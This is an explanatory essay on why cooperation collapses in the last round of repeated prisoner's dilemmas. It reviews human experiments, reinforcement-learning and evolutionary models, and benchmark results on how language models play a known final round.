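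People who try to defect first don't seem to consider that their opponent may be planning the same. In *Team versus Individual Play in Finitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, Kagel and McGee (2016) had pairs of teammates choose their moves together and recorded their messages to each other. According to Embrey and colleagues' summary, players guessed when their opponents would defect and tried to defect one round earlier, without allowing for opponents who reasoned the same way. This is some evidence that people don't reason from similarity, at least when they have no particular reason to think their opponents are like them.

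### Why longer games start more cooperatively

People might cooperate more in longer games because they find it harder to reason back from a distant end. Embrey and colleagues tested this by calculating the lowest probability a player must assign to its partner using grim trigger, rather than constant defection, for grim trigger to earn as much as constant defection. This probability is *l*/(*H* − 1 + *l* − *g*), where *H* is the number of rounds, *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and *l* is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both *g* and *l* are measured as multiples of the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the standard payoffs, *g* is 1 and *l* is 0.5, so the probability for a ten-round game is 1/17.

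In the experiment, the required probability was 19% in the longer low-temptation game and 100% in the shorter high-temptation one. The researchers chose payoffs that made this probability about 41% in both of the other games, although one was twice as long as the other. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between those two games, so length seems to encourage early cooperation mainly by raising its value, rather than by making it harder to reason backward from the last round.

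A known ending still affects cooperation, apart from the game's length. Dal Bó (2002), in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, compared games of fixed length with games that ended at random but had the same expected length. For example, a game with a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round lasts four rounds on average, so it was compared with a fixed four-round game. People cooperated much more in the first round when the ending was random. In the fixed four-round games, last-round cooperation fell with experience from 25% to 8% with one set of payoffs, and from 20% to 12% with the other.

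### Reputation and altruism

Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model, in which a self-interested player cooperates because their partner might be a committed reciprocator. Everyone in the experiment made 200 choices. One group played 20 ten-round games, with the same partner throughout each game, and another changed partners after every round. In two other groups, people knew there was a chance that their partner in a game was a computer playing tit-for-tat. The chance was 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other.

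Cooperation was highest in the group with the 50% chance and lowest in the group that kept changing partners, as the model predicts. By the end of the experiment, last-round cooperation was below 10% in all three groups that kept their partners for a whole game. But people who changed partners every round, and so couldn't build a reputation, kept cooperating some of the time. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are altruistic.

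Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, compared the two explanations. They had 40 students play 20 one-shot games, each with a new partner, and arranged the pairings so that no choice could influence a later partner. Cooperation averaged 38% in the first ten games and 22% in the last ten. Another 30 students played ten one-shot games and then two ten-round games, in which they cooperated 52% and 57% of the time. In the last rounds of the ten-round games, 14 of 60 moves (23%) were cooperative, close to the 22% in the later one-shot games.

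Because more than half of the students were still cooperating in round 9, that rate also implies that fewer than half of those cooperators cooperated again in round 10.

The reputation model fitted the details poorly. It predicted that cooperation would drop below 10% by round 5, and only three of 30 pairs played entirely as predicted. Simple altruism did no better, because it can't explain why cooperation was so much more common in the longer games or why it fell so sharply at the end.

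Cooper and colleagues estimated that about one student in eight was an altruist. Almost none of them cooperated every time, which suggests that their kindness depended on what they expected from their partner. In the researchers' model, an altruist gets a "warm glow" from cooperating that is worth a certain number of points. Cooperating earns 200 fewer points than defecting if the partner cooperates, and 350 fewer if the partner defects. Someone whose warm glow is worth 250 points will cooperate only if they think the chance that their partner will cooperate is above two thirds. They might well cooperate in round 10 after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, but defect against a stranger.

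Some people keep cooperating even after long experience. Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (*Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, 2017) recruited 94 people online to play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays. The first defection moved earlier, as Embrey and colleagues also report, but cooperation had mostly stabilised by the end of the first week. About 40% of the participants never defected first, even though this cost them a significant amount. With random pairing, two such people would meet in about 16% of games and cooperate in every round, including the last. That alone would produce several times as much last-round cooperation as Embrey and colleagues found among experienced students.

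### Cooperating with a machine

Some cooperation at the end may be a mistake. Duffy and colleagues removed two other explanations, kindness to another person and doubt about the opponent's strategy, by telling participants that their opponent was a computer playing grim trigger. The screen also showed the computer's next move before participants chose their own. They tested 100 students and 149 online workers, all of whom first had to pass a quiz on the rules.

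These games ended at random, so they had no known last round. The closest case is a game with only a 10% chance of continuing. In that game, always cooperating earned 83 points on average, while always defecting earned 123. Even so, students cooperated on 9.5% of their first moves and workers on 25.5% of theirs.

Some people cooperated after they had already defected, which is even harder to explain by strategy. Cooperating at that point earned 15 points instead of 30 and could not bring any later benefit. About half of each group did this at least once, and 24% of the students and 30% of the workers did it in three or more of the 13 games that lasted long enough. These mistakes became less common with experience, and people who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking made fewer of them.

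Subtracting these error rates from the last-round rates in other experiments would be wrong, because the games and the amount of practice differed. But experienced students cooperated in only 3% or 4% of last rounds in Embrey and colleagues' experiment, and mistakes alone could account for that.

### Do people reason from similarity?

The best-known evidence that people might reason from correlation comes from Shafir and Tversky's *Thinking through Uncertainty* (1992). In the study, 80 Princeton students played a series of one-shot games, each supposedly against a different person. In the prisoner's dilemmas, they cooperated 3% of the time when told beforehand that the other player had defected, 16% when told the other had cooperated, and 37% when they weren't told.

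Altruism and reciprocity do not easily explain this result. A person who cares only about outcomes, including the other player's points, should cooperate under uncertainty only if they would cooperate in at least one of the two known cases. Based on the rates above, at most 19% of choices could meet this condition.

Reasoning from correlation would easily explain why a person might cooperate before learning the other player's move but defect afterward. While that move is unknown, the person's own choice may be evidence about it. Once the move is known, their choice is no longer evidence about it, and defecting earns more points. Knowing the move is similar to being paired with a copy whose last move is fixed.

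Shafir and Tversky gave a different explanation. They thought people who don't know the other player's move often fail to work through what they would do in each case, and instead consider which outcome would be best for both players. They also suggested "quasi-magical" thinking, in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's without believing it can. They found a similar tendency in a version of Newcomb's problem, where about two thirds of participants took only one box when told that a program had predicted their choice with 85% accuracy.

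Learning the other player's move may also change how people see the game, since they now have an advantage over someone who chose without knowing theirs. The size of the effect varies between experiments. *A quantum probability explanation for violations of "rational" decision theory* (Pothos and Busemeyer, 2009) lists four. On average, people cooperated 34% of the time when they knew the other player had cooperated and 45% when they didn't know the other's move. In one of the four, by the economist Rachel Croson, the rates were almost equal, at 68% and 70%.

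A second kind of evidence comes from research on social projection, the tendency to expect others to think and act like oneself. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee found in 1977 that people who cooperate in social dilemmas expect more cooperation from others than defectors do. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel similarly found that people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas tended to overestimate how likely others were to use the same strategy they did. *Social Projection Can Solve Social Dilemmas* (Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone, 2012) argues that such expectations can lead even self-interested people to cooperate.

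The influence may run the other way. People who already expect their partner to cooperate may cooperate to return the kindness, and people who have defected may tell themselves that others would have done the same. To show that people reason from correlation, an experiment would have to establish that they expect different moves from their partner depending on which move they imagine making, and that this difference is why they choose as they do.

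Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that projection can be reasonable, because a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population. Someone who starts out considering every rate of cooperation equally likely should put the chance that a stranger cooperates at 2/3 if they cooperate themselves and at 1/3 if they defect. Either way, the probability that the stranger's choice matches theirs is 2/3.

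The payoffs determine whether that is high enough. In Shafir and Tversky's game, players earned 75 points each for mutual cooperation, 30 each for mutual defection, 85 for defecting on a cooperator and 25 for cooperating with a defector. With these payoffs, a player reasoning from correlation should cooperate if the match probability exceeds 57%. With the standard payoffs, the threshold is 5/7, or about 71%, so the same person should defect. In Embrey and colleagues' games, the threshold was 77% with low temptation and 87% with high temptation.

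Experience also makes a person's own choice less informative about what others will do. Suppose someone starts with no idea how common cooperation is, then watches 20 strangers play the last round. Their own choice should then change their estimate of how common it is by only about four percentage points, which is far too little to justify cooperating under any of these payoffs. Last-round cooperation could therefore fall with practice because people learn less about others from their own choices. It could equally fall because they make fewer mistakes, or because conditionally kind people become disillusioned.

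### From strangers to copies

The experiments with human partners give a rough base rate. A last-round cooperation rate of 20% would not be unusual among inexperienced strangers, so the same rate between copies would be weak evidence that they had reasoned from their similarity. The base rate should come from players with the same payoffs, experience and history of cooperation as the copies, because all three make a large difference to the rate.

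But low cooperation between strangers doesn't show that people would ignore a much stronger correlation. Nobody in these experiments had good reason to expect a partner to match their last move 90% of the time. An experimenter could come closer to that by first having people make choices in 20 unrelated dilemmas. Some would then be paired with a partner who had made the same choice in 19, and others with a partner who had made the same choice in only ten. Partners in both groups would need to have cooperated equally often, so that any difference in the last round wasn't just due to how kind they seemed.

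## How trained and evolving agents behave when episodes end

People rarely meet anyone who is sure to choose as they do, but a programmer can give both players in a game the same policy. Even so, players that share a policy often learn to defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because most training methods adjust each player's moves as if its partner's moves were fixed.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which moves earn it more reward. It plays many episodes, each of which is here one complete repeated game. In each round the program observes something about the game, such as the previous moves, and its policy gives a probability for each possible move. A training algorithm changes the policy to favour moves that led to more points. The program also needs exploration, which means trying moves that currently look worse, because otherwise it might never find out that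 they are better.

Value-based methods, such as Q-learning, estimate how many points each move will earn from the current round to the end of the episode, and mostly choose the move with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods directly change the probability of each move. A simple example is REINFORCE, which *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) applies to the prisoner's dilemma. It credits each move with all the points the player earns from that round onward, and makes moves with more credit more likely. The neural-network methods DQN (value-based) and PPO (policy-gradient) appear in several of the experiments below.

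### Why cooperation disappears from the last round first

In round 10, the credit for a move is just that round's payoff. Defecting earns 1 to 2 points more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so training favours it. The training signal is also clearer than in earlier rounds, where the credit for a move includes points from all later moves.

Against a tit-for-tat partner, learning to defect in round 10 makes cooperation in round 9 more valuable, because the partner will then cooperate in round 10 while the learner defects. The learner should therefore settle on the best reply to tit-for-tat, which is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, credits this finding to Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites, whose learning programs in 1996 experiments cooperated with tit-for-tat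 until the last round when the horizon was fixed, and indefinitely when there was no horizon.

If the partner is learning too, it also starts defecting in round 10. Cooperating in round 9 then no longer leads the partner to cooperate in round 10, so training removes round 9 cooperation next. Defection can spread backward in this way without either program reasoning about the end of the game, much as it did among the students in Selten and Stoecker's experiment.

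Many pairs of learners never establish cooperation that could unravel from the last round. At the start of training both usually play almost at random, so neither rewards the other's cooperation, and defection earns more in every round. Sandholm and Crites's learners often ended in mutual defection when they played each other. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) used REINFORCE to train policies that remembered one round, and cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs made it the dominant choice. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes cooperative equilibria as "notoriously hard to converge to" for players that maximise their own reward, even in the endless game. Defection in the last round therefore reveals little about a learner that also defected in every earlier round.

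### Two slopes for the same policy

Suppose a player cooperates in the last round with probability *x* and its partner with probability *y*. Adding up the four possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability, gives the player's average score:

3*xy* + 0 × *x*(1 − *y*) + 5(1 − *x*)*y* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*) = 1 − *x* + 4*y* − *xy*

If a training algorithm changes *x* and treats *y* as fixed, the slope of this score is −(1 + *y*). This slope is always negative, so the algorithm lowers *x* until the player always defects.

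If one policy controls both players, *x* and *y* are equal, and the score becomes 1 + 3*x* − *x*². Its slope is 3 − 2*x*, which is positive for all *x* from 0 to 1. An algorithm that follows this slope raises *x* until both players always cooperate.

| Current chance of cooperating | Slope if only the player's own chance changes | Slope if both players' chances change together |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.1 | 2.8 |
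| 50% | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| 90% | −1.9 | 1.2 |

The second slope can be negative in some prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and mutual defection gives each player 3, while the other two payoffs are still 5 and 0. The shared score is then 3 − *x* + 2*x*², which falls as *x* rises from 0 to 1/4. A policy that starts below 1/4 will drift to defection, although both players would do better if they always cooperated. This happens because rare cooperation nearly always meets defection, and one player cooperating alone lowers the pair's total from 6 to 5.

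When one policy plays both sides, the slope that training follows depends on how it credits points to moves. In self-play, REINFORCE normally credits each player's points only to that player's move. To follow the slope of the whole policy, it would have to credit each player's points to both moves, since the same policy produced both. The table shows the credit each move receives when the policy cooperates half the time, which makes the four outcomes equally likely.

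| Outcome | Own move only: cooperating | Own move only: defecting | Both moves: cooperating | Both moves: defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Only the first cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second cooperates | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 6 | 12 | 22 | 14 |

With the usual rule, defecting receives twice as much credit as cooperating. With the other rule, cooperating receives more.

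PPO and other standard policy-gradient methods credit each player's points only to its own moves, and Q-learning does the equivalent when it updates its value estimates. *Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) adds a term for the partner's move to train agents that cooperate with themselves. Methods that score whole policies against their own copies and keep the best ones also follow the gradient that includes this term.

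Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, training one policy on its own score in self-play is equivalent to training players that share their rewards. In the last round, for instance, this holds because when the policy cooperates more, each player gains from its copy's extra cooperation exactly what its own extra cooperation gives the copy. Training against a copy therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as training it to increase the pair's total reward.

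This makes the resulting cooperation hard to interpret. Training a policy only against its copy doesn't reward it for treating other partners differently, so it may cooperate in the last round with anyone. The correlation between the players shaped the policy during training, but the policy needn't represent that correlation when it chooses a move. To learn to cooperate only with copies, it would need to train with other partners as well and have some way to distinguish them from copies, such as a signal of similarity.

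### What exploration does to the correlation

Two copies that each cooperate 90% of the time, using separate random draws, make the same move in 82% of last rounds. That is above the 5/7 threshold for cooperating with a copy, but the threshold applies when the partner is equally likely to match either move. Here the partner cooperates 90% of the time whether the learner cooperates or defects. Cooperating earns 2.7 points on average and defecting earns 4.6, so the learner's experience favours defection.

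If a programmer gave both copies of a learner the same random draws, their moves would always match. Cooperating would then earn 3 points and defecting 1, so an ordinary learner would learn to cooperate. More generally, a learner should come to cooperate if its partner matches its move more than 5/7 of the time, both when it cooperates and when it defects. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), standard learners faced versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, and learned the action with the highest expected utility in both.

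A learner can thus behave like an evidential reasoner without any view about causes, provided its moves and its copy's moves are correlated in its experience. Independent exploration removes that correlation. When one copy tries defecting, the other usually keeps cooperating, so the learner records 5 points for a move that would earn 1 if the shared policy adopted it and both copies defected.

### What value-based learners can converge to

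Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study the general form of this problem in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). In an ordinary learning problem, the reward depends on the situation and the action. They let it also depend on the policy, which is the set of probabilities from which the learner draws its action.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not the particular action. It fills the opaque box with probability equal to the learner's chance of taking only that box. The opaque box holds 10 when filled, and the transparent box holds 5. Always taking only the opaque box earns 10, and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the current policy, taking both boxes on a given occasion earns 5 more than taking only the opaque one.

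A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is a best action given that policy. Always taking one box fails this condition, because someone with that policy would get 15 by taking both boxes once. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, assuming that its estimates become accurate and that it eventually chooses the action with the highest estimate almost every time. Under any other policy, the learner would come to estimate a higher value for an action other than one it was taking, and it would switch.

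If a learner's partner in a symmetric game follows the learner's own policy, a policy is ratifiable only if two players using it would be in a Nash equilibrium. In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets this condition. The result extends to the whole game if the learner observes the round number and keeps trying both moves in every situation, because backward induction then applies to its estimates. The only policy it can settle on is to defect in every round. A trained pair that cooperates early and defects at the end must have stopped learning too soon or explored too little to reach that policy.

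Without enough exploration, the condition is much weaker, because the learner's estimates have to be accurate only for actions it keeps taking. It can therefore settle on any policy that always makes the same move. Suppose two copies share one set of estimates, never explore, and start with estimates of 4 points for cooperating in the last round and 4.5 for defecting. They both defect and get 1 point each, which lowers the estimate for defecting. Once it falls below the estimate for cooperating, they both cooperate and get 3 points each. If the estimate for defecting is by then below 3, they cooperate from then on and never learn that defecting alone would earn 5.

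A learner's policy may also never converge. Bell and colleagues show that if a learner keeps taking several actions at lasting frequencies, those actions must be equally good when each is followed consistently. Always cooperating earns 3 points and always defecting earns 1, so the learner can't keep mixing the two at lasting frequencies. But it could still cooperate in nearly every last round without its policy ever converging.

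For example, suppose two copies share estimates that are averages of past payoffs, and each explores 1% of the time. They have mostly cooperated, and the average for defecting is just below 3. One copy then tries defecting and gets 5, which raises that average above 3. Both defect in the next game and get 1 each, which brings the average back down, and they return to cooperation. Each mutual defection adds two payoffs of 1, which offset about two exploratory payoffs of 5, so about half of the exploratory defections lead to mutual defection. Each copy therefore defects in about 2% of last rounds, half of them by exploring. If the copies kept separate estimates, only the explorer would switch, and it would keep earning 5 until its partner switched too. If both copies begin by defecting, a copy that tries cooperating earns 0, so they have no reason to change.

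Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for later work, but the negative slope derived above shows that an ordinary policy-gradient learner will move towards defection in a single last round. They also note that learners that assign values to whole policies, instead of single actions, generally converge to the policy with the best evidential score. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) pursues the idea of evaluating policies more directly and implements an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems.

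### When a learner can recognise the last round

In a ten-round game, a policy that observes only the previous round's moves has to treat round 10 like any other round that follows mutual cooperation. Against tit-for-tat, defecting after mutual cooperation gains 2 points in round 10, but doing so in any of rounds 2 to 9 loses a point overall, even if the learner cooperates again immediately afterwards. Training therefore favours cooperation throughout, including in the last round. Giving the policy the round number removes this reason to cooperate in round 10. A neural network with memory may be able to count the rounds and recognise the last one even without being given the number.

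Episodes of random length have no known last round, even if the policy observes how many rounds it has played. If a researcher trains a policy on such episodes and then tests it on games of exactly ten rounds, any cooperation in round 10 only reflects what the policy learned to do when another round was likely.

Discounting makes later points count for less. In an endless game it works much like a continuation probability, but it gives a learner no reason to cooperate in a known last round. How the program handles the end of the game can matter more. Many algorithms add an estimate of future points to the points a move has just earned. If the program still adds this estimate after round 10, it trains the learner as if the game continued.

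In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023), cooperation depends on the game being endless. The two players share one set of value estimates and remember only the previous round. If the estimates start out optimistic enough, and the exploration and learning rates are low enough, the players move from constant defection to the Pavlov strategy, which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects otherwise. Two Pavlov players therefore return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection.

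For Pavlov to last, the discount factor (the value now of a point in the next round) must exceed the gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the difference between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With the payoffs used here, that ratio is 2/2 = 1, so no learner that discounts future points could sustain it. Bertrand and colleagues used other payoffs. They stress that cooperative equilibria of this kind need infinitely many rounds, so their theorem doesn't predict what happens in a last round. They also describe earlier work in which learners with no memory of past moves learned to cooperate. Retaliation can't explain that cooperation, so cooperation between learners needn't be reciprocity, even in an endless game.

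### Evolving populations

Evolution can remove last-round cooperation in the same way as ordinary training. Suppose a share *y* of a large population whose members meet at random still cooperates in the last round. Members who defect there earn 1 + *y* more points than those who cooperate, so they leave more descendants, and *y* falls. The force against cooperation is the same as the slope for a learner that treats its partner as fixed.

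The result changes if relatives often meet. Suppose a player meets a copy of itself with probability *r* and otherwise a random member of the population, in which a share *y* cooperates in the last round. Last-round cooperators do better than defectors when 2*r* is greater than (1 − *r*)(1 + *y*). This requires *r* to exceed about 1/3 when cooperators are rare and about 1/2 when nearly everyone cooperates. Evolution could therefore preserve last-round cooperation between copies even if no individual reasoned about correlation.

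Most simulations of the finite game have paired players at random. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, argued that cooperation did well in Axelrod's best-known simulation because Axelrod had restricted the available strategies, which left a game with many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection. Nachbar's own simulations kept the equilibria of the finite game. Defectors eventually eliminated cooperation in them, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first.

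Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied how strategies evolve in games of ten rounds and other lengths. Their basic players use threshold strategies, as most experienced people do, and differ only in the round from which they plan to defect. The population starts with players willing to cooperate in all ten rounds. Players who defect only in round 10 take over first, then those who defect from round 9, and so on until nearly everyone defects from the start. Cooperation then returns, in cycles, only if the mutation rate is high enough to keep producing new cooperators.

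Two other kinds of strategy can bring cooperation back even at low mutation rates. "Followers" defect in round 1 but switch to cooperation if their partner cooperated in it. "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever their partner does. Among constant defectors, Followers score the same as everyone else, so their numbers can grow by chance. Once there are enough Followers, Convincers do well and cooperation spreads, until players who defect a little earlier undermine it again. These cycles occur for a wider range of payoffs in longer games, but the cooperative phases take up less of the time as the mutation rate falls.

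Lindgren and Verendel plot average payoffs and the shares of different strategies, but not how often players cooperate in each round. However, a strategy that cooperates in round 10, the last round, never scores more than an otherwise identical one that defects there. So when cooperation returns, it does so because of what players do in the opening rounds, and they gain no lasting reason to cooperate in the last one.

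### Experiments with trained pairs

Baker trained neural networks with PPO in games that had a 10% chance of ending after each round. Each player got 2 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 4 and the cooperator got −2. The two players normally used the same policy, though in training each had a 10% chance of using an earlier version of it. Agents trained only on their own reward learned to defect throughout, as one would expect if each player's reward were credited only to its own moves.

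Other agents were trained on a mixture of their own and their partner's rewards. The mixture was chosen at random for each episode, and the agents received noisy information about it. They learned to cooperate with each other and to defect more often against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator. They still did both when Baker tested them with purely selfish rewards. A player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives its partner 4. Cooperating was therefore the better move, even if no round followed, in any training episode where the partner's points had more than a third of the weight in an agent's reward. This gave the agents direct practice in cooperating for reasons other than reciprocity.

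Baker's tests lasted exactly ten rounds, but the agents observed only the current round number, not the length of the game. Baker reports total defections per game, without a separate figure for round 10. In a related test with three agents, one trained agent watched the others and played only in the final round. It defected more often on a constant defector than on a constant cooperator, although neither would have another chance to respond. The agent didn't know the game was ending, so this shows that it had learned a reciprocal habit, but not how it would behave in a known last round.

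The clearest evidence about a known ending comes from a pricing game. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024) trained pairs of simulated airlines, 100 with PPO and 100 with DQN, to sell a limited stock of tickets over 20 steps. Both airlines earn more if they keep prices high, but each can gain by undercutting the other, so high prices correspond to cooperation. The airlines observed the current step and did not share network weights. On a scale from 0 for competitive profits to 1 for monopoly profits, PPO pairs averaged 0.43 and DQN pairs 0.23.

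Within an episode, DQN pairs gradually raised their prices, then both undercut near the end. Without a limit on stock, they started with high prices but still undercut at the end. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that these learners had learned that nobody can punish late defection, but had not reasoned backward from this to defecting from the first step.

PPO pairs, by contrast, started with very high prices and undercut each other gradually, but were still at what Friedrich and colleagues call the collusive level when the episode ended. Reasoning about a copy cannot explain this, since each seller had its own network and trained on its own profits. They may not have finished learning to compete. The limited stock also complicates the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because a seller that is running out of tickets gains less by undercutting.

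Hiding the current step from the sellers lowered the scores slightly, to 0.36 for PPO and 0.19 for DQN. The sellers could still get a rough idea of the time from the number of tickets left, which may be why hiding the step didn't make them collude more. Longer episodes produced more collusion. When PPO learned from many parallel episodes, the sellers competed from start to finish, so late cooperation depended partly on the number of parallel episodes, which programmers often choose for speed.

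Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents that had to work out from a partner's moves what kind of partner it was. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs that chose each move based on the previous round, using randomly set probabilities. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other, while agents trained only against other learners learned to defect.

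They also learned to defect when told at the start of each game which kind of partner they had. Knowing that its partner was also a learner did not lead an agent to cooperate, though the learners were not exact copies and nothing in their training rewarded them for matching moves. Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by noting that an agent that adapts to its partner during a game can be extorted, and that when two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation. This pressure works only while the agents still have later rounds in which to adapt.

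Weis and colleagues ran every game for exactly 100 rounds, which they thought was long enough to approximate an endless game for their small networks. One of their two methods chose moves by simulating 15 rounds ahead, so the ending could have affected its calculations only in about the last 15 rounds. They plot how cooperation changes within games but do not discuss round 100. Their explanation implies that cooperation should fall at the end if the agents could count to round 100.

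## Language models told which round is the last

A learning program usually has to play many episodes before it responds to the end of a game, but a language model can be told about the ending in one sentence of its prompt, and it has already learned from a large amount of text about the prisoner's dilemma. Some models defect in almost every last round, while others cooperate far more often than experienced people do. In most of these experiments, the models weren't told whether their partner was a copy of the same model, so they had little reason to consider whether it would reason as they did.

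### Five models in a ten-round game

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played one game against each of the others and one against itself, for 15 games in total. One version of the prompt read "The interaction lasts 10 rounds", and the other read "at least 10 rounds". Before every move, the model received the rules, the standard payoffs, the full history and the current round number. It had to answer L to cooperate or R to defect, with no explanation.

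When told the game would last "at least 10 rounds", every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games. The other four models still cooperated in every round.

GPT-5 therefore earned 32 points against each of the other models but only 28 against itself. It played like a self-interested reciprocator that expected its partner to cooperate until the end, as four of its five partners did.

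Neither pattern changed with the partner, so neither is evidence that the models responded to whether they were playing a copy. But the experiment could hardly have detected such a response, because the prompt described every partner only as "another agent". Both players had cooperated for the first nine rounds of every game, so each model read the same text before its last move, whoever its partner was. Pal and colleagues had also chosen settings that make a model's answers nearly repeatable. The 15 games therefore provide little more evidence about the last round than asking each model the same question a few times would.

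### A benchmark that had to be withdrawn

These prompts did at least give the models the information they needed to recognise the last round. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* corrects an experiment that did not. In the first version, from March 2026, the researchers described a prisoner's dilemma whose length was hidden but had a known upper limit. Backward induction could have started from the last possible round, as in Carroll's argument, so they compared the models' cooperation with a prediction of constant defection.

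Every game lasted 15 rounds, and the prompts gave the current round number but no information about when the game would end. The models cooperated in about 89% to 95% of their valid moves and continued to do so through round 15. The researchers first treated this as a departure from backward induction but withdrew the comparison in the second version of their paper.

They also found that when a limit on response length had left a model's answer empty, their software had silently replaced it with a fixed move. This affected every type of game they studied. A missing answer replaced with cooperation looks exactly like a decision to cooperate. Models that reason at length are the most likely to reach such a limit, and also the most likely to work out what a last round means. The cooperation rates in the corrected version therefore include only valid answers.

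### Round 10 across 25 models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) provides the largest set of last-round results, from tests of 25 models on 38 games. The analysis of endings covers 7,668 ten-round sequences from games in which players can cooperate. These games include four prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, as well as others such as one in which diners split a restaurant bill. The prompts stated the total number of rounds and the current round. Unlike Pal and colleagues, Affonso let the models write out their reasoning before choosing.

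The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves for some of the models.

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100 | 64.8 | 56.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 |
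| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 cooperated in about a third to a half of their games in round 9 but almost completely stopped in round 10. GPT-5 Nano defected from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9.

Affonso reports in the abstract that Anthropic's frontier models cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Affonso counts among them, cooperated only 32% of the time in that round, about half its rate in round 9. It seems to have responded to the ending in some games and not in others.

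Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models' play with the reputation-building equilibrium of Kreps and colleagues. Self-interested reciprocity is a simpler explanation that predicts the same pattern against a tit-for-tat partner.

### Is cooperation a terminal value?

Affonso suggests that the more cooperative Claude models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", meaning that they value it for its own sake. They cite fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning even in the last round. Affonso also acknowledges that these models may just not be inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

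The 57% rate is hard to interpret because it combines results from very different partners. Affonso tested the nine frontier models only against programs with fixed strategies, including one that always defects. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated, but less than 5% after its partner defected. Its cooperation rate fell from 100% in round 1 to 71% in round 2, once it had seen its partner's first move. Much of its defection in round 10 may therefore be retaliation, and it may have cooperated far more than 57% of the time with partners that had cooperated.

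If so, the results also show less about the last round than they seem to. Affonso lists 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma. A program that strictly follows tit-for-tat would cooperate in round 10 against seven of them, and half the time against one that moves at random. It might also cooperate against two more, depending on how they open. Its overall rate would be between 58% and 73%. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore about as cooperative in round 10 as a program that takes no account of the ending. (This is only a rough comparison, because Affonso's percentages also include other games.)

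If Claude Opus 4.6 values cooperation for its own sake, it must value only cooperation with partners that also cooperate, because it stopped cooperating whenever its partner defected. Affonso reports a result that fits this: in the standard prisoner's dilemma, the frontier Claude models cooperated 100% of the time with a program that always cooperates, which includes round 10. This would count against self-interest if the models had known that the program would cooperate regardless, but they knew only that it had cooperated nine times. Each model also played only one such game, because Affonso ran a single trial for each combination of frontier model, partner and game.

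The frontier models never played against themselves, so Affonso's data can't show how they would treat a copy in the last round. The 16 cheaper models did play against themselves, with five trials of each game. Affonso has published the moves for every round, and the trial files record both players, so other researchers could separate these games from the rest. Gemini 3 Flash would be useful to examine because it also cooperates for much of the game and defects at the end.

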